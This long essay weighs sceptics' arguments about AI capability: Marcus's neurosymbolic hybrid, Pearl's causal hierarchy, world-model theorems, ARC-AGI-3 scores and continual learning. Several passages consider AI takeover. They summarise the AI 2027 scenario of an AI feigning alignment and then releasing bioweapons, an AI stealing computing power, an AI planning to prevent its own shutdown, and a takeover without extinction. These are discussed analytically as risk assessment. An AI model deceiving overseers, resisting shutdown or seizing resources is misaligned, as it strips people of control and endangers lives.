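A newer version of the old argument is popular on the political left, according to Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*. The novelist Cory Doctorow calls AI "just a word guessing program", and other writers say that LLMs can't understand anything and never will. The article criticizes these writers for treating questions about AI's present and future abilities as settled.

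Doctorow's description fits pretraining fairly well, though it leaves out the later training. Whether guessing words can teach a network about causes is a separate dispute, and neither answer would make the system harmless. An LLM agent's command can break into a server whether or not the agent "understands" servers. On a smaller scale, AlphaZero beat the best chess program without anything like a human idea of what a game is.

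Predictions that LLMs would soon stop improving have a poor record. Scott Alexander reviews several in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, from the autumn of 2026. In 2022, Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 couldn't count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Pinker doubted that bigger models would fix such failures. A year later, Pinker noted that AI still couldn't infer that a person alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon. GPT-4 could count the trophies, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

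Pinker's deeper objection is that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep rising past the human level. He argues that any system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers with the argument of a 2017 joke paper, that no machine could ever be larger than a human because size has many dimensions. A snake can be longer than a person but much thinner, yet a cruise ship is still clearly bigger than a person. He also cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that one common factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering.

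So it makes sense to call one model more intelligent than another. But those tests mostly have answers that someone can check, and models still do worse on open-ended work. Pinker's point about experiments also holds, and Silver and Sutton, who are not AI sceptics, make the same point.

### Marcus's hybrid

Marcus objects to something more specific than pattern matching. He thinks neural networks work well on problems that resemble their training examples and become unreliable on ones that don't. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, from early 2026, he illustrates this with the Tower of Hanoi. The player has to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least

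2ⁿ − 1 moves

which is 7 moves for three discs and 1,023 for ten. One short rule is enough for any number of discs: move all but the largest to the spare peg, move the largest, then move the others on top of it. Researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that LLMs could solve small towers but broke down on larger ones, as one would expect of a system that hadn't learned the rule.

Marcus wants to combine neural networks with the symbolic methods of older AI. His design needs symbols that rules can apply to, a store of knowledge, a way to reason from it, and an explicit model of the current situation. In a warehouse robot built this way, a neural network would turn the camera image into statements such as "box A is on box B". The knowledge store would contain the rule that a box can't be lifted while another is on top of it. The reasoning program would infer that A has to move first, and after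 the move, the robot would record in its model that A is on the floor. The same rule would still apply if more boxes arrived than the robot had ever seen.

Gary Marcus blames the lack of such a model for the falsehoods that chatbots invent, a problem he says he raised as early as 2001. According to Assodigitale's *Gary Marcus*, he considers DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold an example of AI done well.

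In the early 2026 post, Marcus describes how researchers at Tufts University tested the idea. They compared a hybrid system against vision-language-action models, which are related to LLMs and control robots, on a block version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

| System | Three blocks | Four blocks, not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with a symbolic planner | 95% | 78% |
| Best vision-language-action model | 34% | 0% |

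The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy. These results solidly support Marcus on tasks of this kind, but a puzzle with a few exact rules suits a symbolic planner unusually well, and nobody has comparable rules for a task like winning a customer's trust.

The result also doesn't show that AGI is far away, even if the current paradigm can't produce it. An LLM agent with a command line can write the Hanoi rule as a short program and run it, which is already a rough hybrid. Marcus wants symbols to have a larger part in the design than that. Still, if the missing piece is a planner that developers can attach to an existing network, the resulting system would be among the possible successors that differ least from today's AI. In an earlier essay that he quotes in the post, Marcus rejected LLMs as a direct route to AGI but expected that other forms of deep learning might eventually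 thrive, especially ones that work well with symbols.

### What researchers said about scaling

Many researchers shared Marcus's doubts in early 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report by 24 experienced researchers. AAAI (2025) found that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. On another question, 61.8% estimated that a system would need to be at least half symbolic techniques to reason at a human level.

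The survey had 475 respondents. About 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only about 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose AI with a physical body. The 76% may therefore be a share of far fewer than 475 people. Few respondents worked at the companies that train the largest models. People at those companies know more about the models but have a financial interest in optimism.

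Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun's view that scaling LLMs won't lead to human-level AI. But the question was about scaling current approaches in general. A researcher who expected AGI to come from LLMs with much more reinforcement learning and better tools could reasonably have said that scaling alone was unlikely to work. The answers also predate most of the progress of 2025 and 2026, so they are weak evidence of what researchers would say now.

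The panel's reasons may remain relevant longer than the percentage. According to The Decoder, the panel found weaknesses including poor long-term planning, no continual learning, no structured memory of past events, and gaps in causal reasoning.

People who doubt that scaling will work can still take the danger seriously. The report's chapter on ethics and safety includes the argument that AI systems could take control, and quotes Alan Turing's 1951 warning to that effect. It adds that AI researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future after several "winters", when the field had promised too much and lost credibility. That habit protected them from hype, but it could also have made them slow to discuss a real danger.

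### The missing steps to extinction

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned on television that humanity might not exist in five years. Marcus replied with *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over or will try soon. He thinks they are not yet superintelligent, though he presumes they will be eventually. He adds that even a superintelligence with a motive would need some way to kill every person, and he has never seen anyone explain one convincingly.

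Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with the ending of *AI 2027*, which is the kind of explanation sceptics have in mind. In it, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe they have solved alignment, spreads biological weapons through major cities in 2030, and sends drones after survivors in bunkers and submarines. Each extra step gives the plan another chance to fail. But an AI could take over without killing anyone if people permanently lost the power to overrule it. Marcus's objection is much stronger against extinction than against a takeover without extinction.

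Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that Marcus nonetheless expects AI to cost lives and considers the White House's reliance on self-regulation inadequate. In a passage quoted by Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, he disagrees with Coxon about timing but finds the account of dangerous thinking inside the two companies plausible. He also blames people who predict doom for enriching those companies, arguing that each warning attracts more investment.

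Forecasts of AI catastrophe differ widely. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which AI systems estimate the chances of AI disasters of various sizes. The systems put the chance that AI kills about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The gap is wider than it looks, because killing everyone is a more extreme event than killing a billion people.

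Harford doubts that anyone can give a sensible figure for the chance of human extinction, since nobody could wait to see whether the forecast was right. Forecasts of smaller disasters can be scored, and a forecaster's record on those might help us judge their forecasts of larger ones. However, Tetlock's project would count an attack in which people used AI as a weapon but not a bloodless takeover. Even its low figures don't justify ignoring the risk, since a 1% chance of a billion deaths is ten million deaths on average.

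### Fast progress and slow institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, which distinguishes their position from the older scepticism it is easily mistaken for. They think AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. Narayanan and Kapoor laid the groundwork in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. It compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects treating AI as a separate species.

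Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people expect a superintelligence to cure nearly every disease quickly, while others reply that medicine is held back by clinical trials, which take years, rather than by drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but ask whether they could be faster, perhaps by testing some drugs in computer simulations. The delays they describe are therefore not fixed, and reforms that bring the benefits of AI sooner could also remove some of what slows it down.

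They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. Their evidence comes from CRUX, a project that gives agents long, messy jobs. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two tests in which agents received the central question of an unpublished AI paper, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The paper's own authors graded the result. In both tests the agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the question, and the authors clearly rejected the agents' papers.

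That matters because the fastest forecasts assume that AI will soon do AI research by itself. But two papers are a small sample, and authors who have already answered a question may judge a different approach harshly. The test also predates the strongest models of November 2026. And agents can speed up research without choosing its direction, as METR's staff concluded they were doing at Anthropic.

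A CRUX agent did much better on a job with clearer steps. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes how the agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. A person had to step in once, when the agent lost track of where it had stored some login details.

Slow institutions offer less protection against a takeover than against sudden economic change. A drug company waits for a trial because the law requires it, but an AI that was stealing computing power wouldn't wait for legal approval. It would still need electricity and spare parts, though, and people who noticed the theft could cut it off. Kapoor and colleagues want to strengthen defences of this kind. They treat alignment as only one part of managing AI's risks, and think the most neglected part is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

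## Whether today's systems learn only correlations

Naudé's "correlation analysis" and Doctorow's "word guessing" are loose versions of a criticism that the computer scientist Judea Pearl makes precisely. Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, said in 2018 that the achievements of deep learning amount to "just curve fitting", meaning that it finds formulas that closely fit recorded data. He has also argued that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning. If he is right on both counts, today's systems are unlikely to take over, because an AI can't plan to prevent its own shutdown unless it can work out what its actions would cause.

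### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, each harder to answer than the one before.

| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | What should we expect of Y when we observe X? | Is a drowning more likely on days when ice cream sells well? |
| Doing | What should we expect of Y if we set X ourselves? | Would closing the ice cream kiosks prevent drownings? |
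| Imagining | Given what happened, what would Y have been if X had been different? | Someone drowned on a warm day. Would it have happened if the day had been cool? |

In the notation of *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026), the answer to the first question is P(Y | X = x) and the answer to the second is P(Y | do(X = x)). The "do" means that someone sets X to x, regardless of what would normally determine it, which researchers call an intervention.

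Suppose half of all days at a beach are warm. Ice cream sales are high on 80% of warm days and 20% of the others. Someone drowns on 10% of warm days and 2% of the others, and ice cream has no effect on drowning. Four out of five days with high sales are warm, so the observed risks are

P(drowning | high sales) = 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.084

P(drowning | low sales) = 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.036

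Now suppose the town council sets the sales itself, by giving ice cream away or by closing the kiosks. Half the days are still warm, whichever it does:

P(drowning | do(high sales)) = P(drowning | do(low sales)) = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.06

Closing the kiosks would save nobody, but a system that had learned only the first two numbers would predict that closing them would cut the risk by more than half.

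More records of the same kind wouldn't help, even if they included the weather. Exactly the same records could come from a world in which sales are high on half of all days for no particular reason, and selling ice cream heats the air, so that 80% of days with high sales turn warm and only 20% of the others do. Drowning would depend on the weather as it does in our world, but closing the kiosks really would lower the risk to 0.036. We reject this explanation because we know that selling ice cream doesn't heat the air, and we didn't learn that from the table of sales and drownings.

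Experiments don't settle every question about what would have happened under other conditions, either. Even if the council could control the weather and measured both risks perfectly, it couldn't say how likely it is that a drowning on a particular warm day would still have happened if the day had been cool. If every day that would bring a drowning in cool weather would also bring one in warm weather, the answer is 2 in 10. If no day would bring a drowning in both, the answer is zero. Choosing between these requires an account of how the accidents happen.

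### What the causal hierarchy theorem forbids

Elias Bareinboim and colleagues generalised this point in the causal hierarchy theorem, published in 2022. Richens and Everitt explain in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that, by this theorem, even perfect knowledge of every observed probability is almost always insufficient to answer every question about interventions. "Almost always" is a technical term here, meaning that exceptions exist but need numbers so finely balanced that nobody would hit on them by choosing at random.

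The theorem still allows some causal questions to be answered from observation, and many more with the help of assumptions. If the council knows that the weather affects both sales and drownings, and that sales don't affect the weather, it can calculate the correct 0.06 from old records. It works out the risk separately for warm and cool days, then averages the two, weighted by how common each kind of day is. Epidemiologists do something similar when a trial would be unethical.

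The theorem also limits what any system can learn from a given kind of data, whatever its architecture. An undiscovered brain-like algorithm or a LeCun-style world model that only watched the beach would face the same limit as a transformer, so replacing the network design would not by itself get an AI beyond correlation. The theorem puts no such limit on a transformer that learns from the results of interventions, so it supports Naudé's description only if today's systems learn from observations alone.

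### Other people's experiments, and the model's own

An LLM only observes human text, but much of that text describes interventions, in which people change something rather than just watch it. Drug trials, repair manuals, bug reports and cookery forums all record what somebody did and what happened next.

The difference between seeing and doing affects the pretraining loss. Suppose the web contained thousands of diary entries from the beach, including many from days when the council closed the kiosks because of a coin toss. The prediction with the lowest average loss puts the chance of a drowning at 3.6% after "few people wanted ice cream today" and at 6% after "the coin came up tails, so the kiosks stayed shut". A network that made the same prediction in both cases would get a higher loss. The text also supplies the assumptions that the table of sales lacked, since it contains a lot about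 what heats the air and nothing to suggest that ice cream does.

Reinforcement learning also lets a model make its own interventions. When a coding agent changes one line, reruns the program and sees the error disappear, it has carried out a small experiment. The result is stronger evidence that the line caused the error than a thousand old programs in which the two occurred together.

A system can even learn how to experiment without having done so during training. In 2023, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network only on recordings of an expert who experimented on small systems of linked variables and then used the findings to reach a goal. Once it could act, the network ran its own experiments on systems with causal structures that had not appeared in training, and used the results. The researchers also found that a pretrained language model could pick up such strategies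 from a few examples in its prompt, particularly if the examples included explanations. A passive learner can therefore get beyond the first level if it has watched others experiment and later gets the chance to act.

None of this proves that an LLM reasons about causes when it answers a causal question. By 2023, LLMs had the best scores on several causal reasoning tests, but Richens and Everitt note that researchers disputed how they achieved those scores. A model that has read many times that smoking causes cancer can repeat it and score as well as one that worked it out from the evidence.

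Varying a problem makes it harder to answer from memory. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) describes a test in which LLMs set up simulations of mechanical systems. The test used 50 kinds of task, each with 20 random sets of numbers, for 1,000 tasks per model. The best open-weight model, a version of Qwen with 27 billion weights, succeeded at 82.1%. When models reasoned before answering, they made noticeably fewer mistakes about motion, inertia and how parts constrain one another. The models could not have memorised these particular answers. But the laws of mechanics are in physics textbooks, so the test shows that LLMs can apply known causal rules, which is easier than finding new ones.

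### Maps inside the networks

Researchers have also looked inside networks for more than a record of which words go together. In the classic experiment, recounted by Richens and Everitt, Li and colleagues trained a small GPT model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. The model never received a picture of the board, yet researchers found the position of the pieces encoded in its internal activity. When they altered that encoded position, the predicted moves changed to suit the new board, even for positions unlike any in training. The model was using this encoded board to choose its predictions, so it had learned more than which moves tend to follow which.

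Larger models have more literal maps. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) estimated the latitude and longitude of cities from the internal activity of a language model with only 1.7 billion weights. On cities not used to fit the method, the estimates had an R² of 0.62 for latitude and 0.66 for longitude. The model had learned this rough map from text.

What a model learns from text alone can even be used inside a model that processes images. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares the internal directions that make different models more likely to output a given word or label, and finds that a single rotation roughly aligns one model's directions with another's. The researchers took the direction for a word from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to a vision-language model's internal representation of one image region. The vision-language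 model then reported that object in that region. The same method worked on an image classifier trained without any text.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that LLMs learn only about words. But an LLM could represent how things are without representing how they would change. For example, knowing a city's coordinates isn't enough to predict what would happen to its trains if a bridge closed.

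### A small model against one 660 times larger

The same limitation applies to a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero published on 29 October 2026. Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* that the pair say they have shown that a small, well-fed AI model forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. What they measured was narrower than that claim.

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) tested the conjecture that models trained on different kinds of data converge on the same representation of the world. They gave 1,024 images to DINOv2, a vision model, and the matching captions to text models. For each image and its caption, they compared the ten nearest neighbours in the vision model's representation with the ten nearest in the text model's. The share of neighbours on both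 lists was 18.4% for their own text model, which has 109 million weights, and 15.4% for Qwen2.5-72B, which has 72 billion. Chance would give about 1%.

The difference comes from what each model learns to relate. The small text model is a JEPA, trained to give similar representations to different descriptions of the same image, such as "a dog runs on the beach" and "a puppy plays by the sea". Next-word prediction relates the beginning of a document to its continuation. Both parts share an author as well as a subject, so part of the network's representation encodes the author's wording, which pictures don't contain.

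Balestriero and LeCun prove that, in an idealised setting, models trained separately on text and images will learn the same representation up to a rotation, provided that their training pairs link the same situations in the world. The proof assumes a finite world, observations that fully determine the situation, unlimited data, and a best solution that is unique apart from rotation. Their experiments support the general idea. In a fair comparison using the same network and texts, next-word prediction scored only 0.111. Training the network as a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) had a large effect, reaching about the same score with 42 times fewer training samples.

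The comparison with big LLMs is less conclusive. For each web image, two of the three training texts came from an image captioning program, so the small model's training data included descriptions generated from the images. In a smaller run, replacing these with paraphrases written by a text-only system cut the score from 0.107 to 0.060. Results also varied across the four training runs. One, which used a different setting, scored only 0.121, though the average of 0.168 was still ahead of Qwen. The LLMs in the comparison date from 2024.

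More importantly, a model can agree with a vision model without understanding the world. The test compares still pictures with captions and doesn't involve acting on anything the pictures show. Balestriero and LeCun say that their analysis doesn't cover JEPAs that predict the results of actions, which are the kind LeCun wants for planning. They also point out that a camera's viewpoint is irrelevant for matching pictures to captions, while a robot that acts through the camera must keep track of it. A representation can therefore score better on this test by dropping information an agent needs. The study is good evidence that next-word prediction is a wasteful way to learn what scenes have in common, but it concerns only association, the first level of Pearl's hierarchy.

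### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Theorists have also studied the second level by asking what an agent must have learned if it behaves well enough. Richens and Everitt prove that any agent able to adapt to a sufficiently wide range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, however its developers built or trained the agent.

The beach example shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent decides each morning whether to station an ambulance there, which is worthwhile only when the risk of a drowning is above 0.05. The ambulance affects what happens to people who get into trouble, but not whether they do. The agent doesn't know the day's weather, but the council announces that it has closed the kiosks. An agent that relies on correlation puts the risk at 0.036 and keeps the ambulance away, while an agent that adapts correctly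 puts it at 0.06 and sends the ambulance.

An outsider can recover the exact number by watching the second agent's choices. The council adds that it will also close the beach on a random share of days, p, without telling the agent which. Nobody drowns on those days, so the risk falls to (1 − p) × 0.06. The agent stops sending the ambulance when p passes one in six, because

(1 − 1/6) × 0.06 = 0.05

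An outsider who knows the cost threshold can work backwards from one in six to 0.06. Repeating this with the kiosks open gives the same answer, which shows that ice cream has no effect. With enough combinations, the outsider can reconstruct the whole network of causes that matter to the decision. The agent's way of choosing must therefore have contained all of that information.

If the agent is slightly worse than the best possible one, the reconstruction is slightly wrong and may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that performed as well as the doctor would need much the same causal knowledge.

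The conditions are strict. The agent must adapt without retraining to every simple intervention on every relevant variable, when someone tells it what has changed. The best decision has to depend on the environment, and the agent's decision must not alter the factors that determine whether it succeeds. The last condition excludes most of what an agent does, but Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove it, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to such cases. The first condition matters more here, because no existing system adapts to every change. An agent that adapts to fewer changes probably has partial causal knowledge.

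The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce such an agent. If the training data are equally consistent with our world and one where ice cream heats the air, no amount of optimisation will enable the agent to distinguish them, and it will fail when someone closes the kiosks.

### Long tasks need a model of consequences

A second theorem comes closer to what today's agents do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that pursues many different goals in an unchanging environment, where a goal can be a series of subgoals. They prove that the agent's choices encode a prediction of what each action leads to, with an error of at most

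error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, and n is the largest number of subgoals in a series. δ is the largest fraction by which the agent can fall short of the best possible success rate, so an agent with a δ of 0.5 succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent.

If an action works half the time and an agent with a δ of 0.5 can handle sequences of 11 subgoals, the agent's choices must encode the action's probability of success to within about 0.32, which is a very weak constraint. With 101 subgoals, the maximum error falls to 0.1. Agents that can handle longer tasks must therefore have more accurate models, even if they often fail.

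In the proof, as in the ambulance example, the agent's choices show what it knows. One could let an agent choose between two goals: having a lamp light up more than 30 times in 100 presses of a lever, or having it light up at most 30 times. A competent agent chooses the more likely outcome. Changing the 30 and finding where the agent switches shows how often it "expects" the lamp to light.

The theorem does not apply to agents that aim only for the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can perform perfectly even if its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. This partly supports the sceptics, since a system that only needed to get the next step right could manage without a world model. It also means that training on longer tasks changes what a system has to learn.

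The researchers tested the method on small artificial environments with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered models that were accurate on average, and these improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

Today's LLM agents can complete software projects that would take a person many hours, and the theorem links this kind of ability to a model of consequences. It is hard to see how an agent could do this across many unfamiliar projects if it had learned only which lines of code tend to appear together. But the proof assumes the agent can see the complete state of its environment, and an agent working on a company's computers sees only part of it. The theorem also shows only that information about consequences is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan.

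The information also has gaps. If an action has a 1% chance of some result, the agent with 101 subgoals may misjudge that chance by two percentage points, twice the true figure, so it could be competent in general but badly mistaken about rare disasters. And when two things change in the same step, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that pursuing new goals in a familiar world takes strictly less causal knowledge than coping with a world that has changed.

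### Working out the rules of a new game

The best-known test of whether AI can discover how an unfamiliar system works is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player isn't told what the controls do or what counts as winning, and has to find out by trying things. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games. The score for each level depends on how many actions the AI needs:

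score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores 1%. Pressing buttons at random until something works is therefore almost useless. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, so it is a demanding standard.

At the launch, every leading model scored below 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 could reach 97.1% on one game with software that people had written for that game, but it scored 0% on another game with the same software. At that point the critics had a strong case, because models that could write programs and pass professional exams could not learn a simple game that ordinary people worked out for themselves.

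Scores then rose very quickly.

| Model | ARC Prize's standard test | With the model's reasoning kept between steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 100% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the last figure, which comes from results the foundation released on 4 December. The team Tufa Labs won the foundation's separate competition, where winning programs are open source and run offline, with 72.56%.

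GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation's testers observed that it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the game and plan its moves. This looks much like the explicit model of the situation that Marcus thinks neural networks lack, though the network wrote the symbols itself, without a separate reasoning program.

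How much credit the model deserves is disputed. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the near-perfect score to the surrounding software, which OpenAI supplied. In the standard test, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. OpenAI's software also preserved its reasoning between steps and condensed long histories. This software is very different from the hand-written strategies that failed on new games in March. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes François Chollet, who devised the test, as accepting general settings that are available to any customer and were not developed for this benchmark. A person who forgot their train of thought after every move would also do badly, so the 37-point gap is better evidence that memory matters than that the model lacks causal understanding.

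A more serious worry is that the companies now know what the test looks like. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, which suggests that it recognised the type of game. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Part of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 may come from practice with this kind of puzzle. Practice can't explain all of it, since the model still has to find the rules of each new game, but it makes the result less general than it looks.

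The games are also unusually easy to experiment on because they are deterministic. The same action in the same position always has the same effect, so one try is enough to find out what a button does. To discover that ice cream doesn't cause drowning, an agent would have to set ice cream sales at random for hundreds of days, because a single day provides almost no evidence. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize's organisers say success on the benchmark doesn't prove AGI, as its closed puzzles lack the open-ended complexity of the real world.

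### What lies beyond correlation

An AI that goes beyond correlation needs either data from interventions, in which someone has changed something rather than only observed it, or correct assumptions about what causes what. It must use these to predict the effects of its own actions, choose experiments that will settle the question when its data are not enough, and apply the results to new situations. It does not need a particular architecture. LeCun's design has a separate part for predicting consequences, but an LLM agent that plays an unfamiliar game better than most people must also be predicting them somehow.

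Today's systems have all of this to some degree. They are strongest in software, mathematics and games, where an experiment takes seconds and costs almost nothing. Software even makes the third level easier, because an agent can rerun a program, but nobody can rerun yesterday at the beach or last year's election. The agent can therefore answer a question about what might have been with an ordinary experiment. To find out whether a program would have crashed without a certain line, it can restore the program to its earlier state, delete the line and run it again.

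Today's systems are weakest where experiments are slow or ambiguous, which is also where the CRUX agents failed to make progress on open research questions. Evidence from Witness suggests that they still struggle with unfamiliar combinations of rules. These limits are real, but they are a matter of degree, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100% in nine months.

A takeover would test the weak side of this profile, because nobody can rehearse one and an AI would rely on its causal knowledge where that knowledge was least tested. An AI of a different kind would have the same difficulty. Unless it also learned from human text, it would start with far less information about how people behave when someone tries to seize power.

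## Whether today's systems can keep learning after training

An AI that tried to hold on to power would soon face problems nobody had trained it for. A person in a new job gets better at it for years, but an LLM agent starts every session with the same weights, so it loses anything it learned last time unless it left itself a note. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares such an agent to the man in the film *Memento* who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on himself.

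Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, researchers often list it first among the things AI still needs for AGI. In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" and did not expect anyone to solve it within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed.

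The dispute matters for takeover because a system that could learn whatever skills it lacked would not need people to prepare it for each new job, as Byrnes expects of brain-like AGI. Developers could not keep an ability from such a system by leaving that ability out of training.

Definitions of learning vary. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts an agent as learning if it uses experience to update its weights, its saved notes, or both. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the system must learn during one uninterrupted life, without resets or being told where one task ends and the next begins. Byrnes cares most about whether a system gains new understanding as well as new information. He argues that no filing system would let a 15-year-old skip the twenty years it takes to become a world expert.

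### Byrnes's argument about frozen weights

In March 2026 Byrnes argued that a model can't learn how to keep learning by imitating something that keeps learning. His example begins with a deep Q-network, a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error. It starts with random weights, changes them as it plays, and becomes skilled over a million steps.

Suppose developers train a transformer on the full record of this play, so that it predicts each next move as an LLM predicts the next word. They then freeze its weights and let it play. Byrnes doubts that it would keep improving past the end of the record, as the original would. The original improves by changing its weights, but the imitator can change only its activations, the temporary numbers a network computes while processing an input. Those activations would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight updates, each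 of which depends on the one before.

An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could imitate a learning algorithm by considering every possible program and finding the one that produced the recorded output. A transformer is limited to calculations that fit into its layers. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to get what a learning algorithm would learn over millions of steps is to run those steps. Developers who do that have built a new learning algorithm and are no longer relying on imitation.

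He accepts that activations can imitate a few weight updates, as researchers showed in 2022, so a future LLM might match what a group of brilliant people could work out in a minute. But he doesn't think it could match the entirely new sciences they would develop in a century sealed off from the world.

Some experiments seem to contradict him. Researchers have trained transformers on records of other programs learning, and the transformers then improved faster than those programs had. Byrnes compares this to watching a friend spend an hour finding a monster's weak point in a video game, then beating the monster in five minutes. The viewer has learned how to beat the monster, not how to learn. A better test would use only records from before the original program mastered its game, then check whether the transformer improved any further. One reader tried something similar by training a small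 recurrent network to imitate a simple rule for choosing among slot machines. The network trained on runs of 50 plays and was still learning at the 100th. It did keep learning past the length of its training runs, but 100 plays is very few compared with millions of steps.

### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes often makes the point with a thought experiment. Developers remove linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) and everything that depends on it from an LLM's training data. They train the model, then put linear algebra textbooks into its context window, the text it can take in at once. Byrnes asks whether the model could then answer hard questions whose answers aren't in the books, and develop the subject further.

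Byrnes strongly predicts that it could not. Most sentences in such a book explain one unfamiliar idea in terms of others. A human student can come to understand it because her brain changes as she studies, so a page that made no sense in January is readable in March, while the LLM's weights stay the same throughout.

The design of the transformer makes this worse. The network produces each token in one forward pass through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on all the text at once but can use only what the layers below it have computed. A result from layer 7 can't reach layer 4, even when the network processes a later word. But some ideas have to be learned in order. For example, nobody can understand eigenvectors, which are vectors that a matrix merely rescales, before understanding what it means to multiply a vector by a matrix. If, to simplify, each layer could form one new idea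 from the ideas below it, a chain of 40 new ideas would not fit into 30 layers, however many textbooks were in the context window. This problem doesn't arise with familiar subjects, because training has already put the ideas into the weights.

### Whether written reasoning gets round the limit

Byrnes's main critic in the discussion replied that models also write. The last layer chooses a token, and the token goes back in at the first layer. With L layers and T tokens of written reasoning, the number of steps that can follow one another is up to

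L × T

A model with 30 layers takes 300,000 steps to produce 10,000 tokens. In those steps, it could work out what a matrix is and write an explanation for its own use. When it reads the explanation back, its early layers would store a representation of the idea, which later passes could look up. For those passes, the stored activations would have much the same effect as changed weights.

Byrnes answers that the model's reasoning only adds more text to a window that already holds textbooks explaining what a matrix is. For each new token, the model has to make sense of the books and its own notes from scratch in one pass, and he thinks no text could explain eigenvectors to it that quickly. Each token also conveys at most 17 bits, because it is one choice out of 100,000, while the activations behind that choice consist of thousands of numbers. Another participant asked what would happen if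 the first layer could directly read the last layer's activations from the previous token. If that were enough, Byrnes would have found a weakness of the standard transformer that a fairly small redesign could fix.

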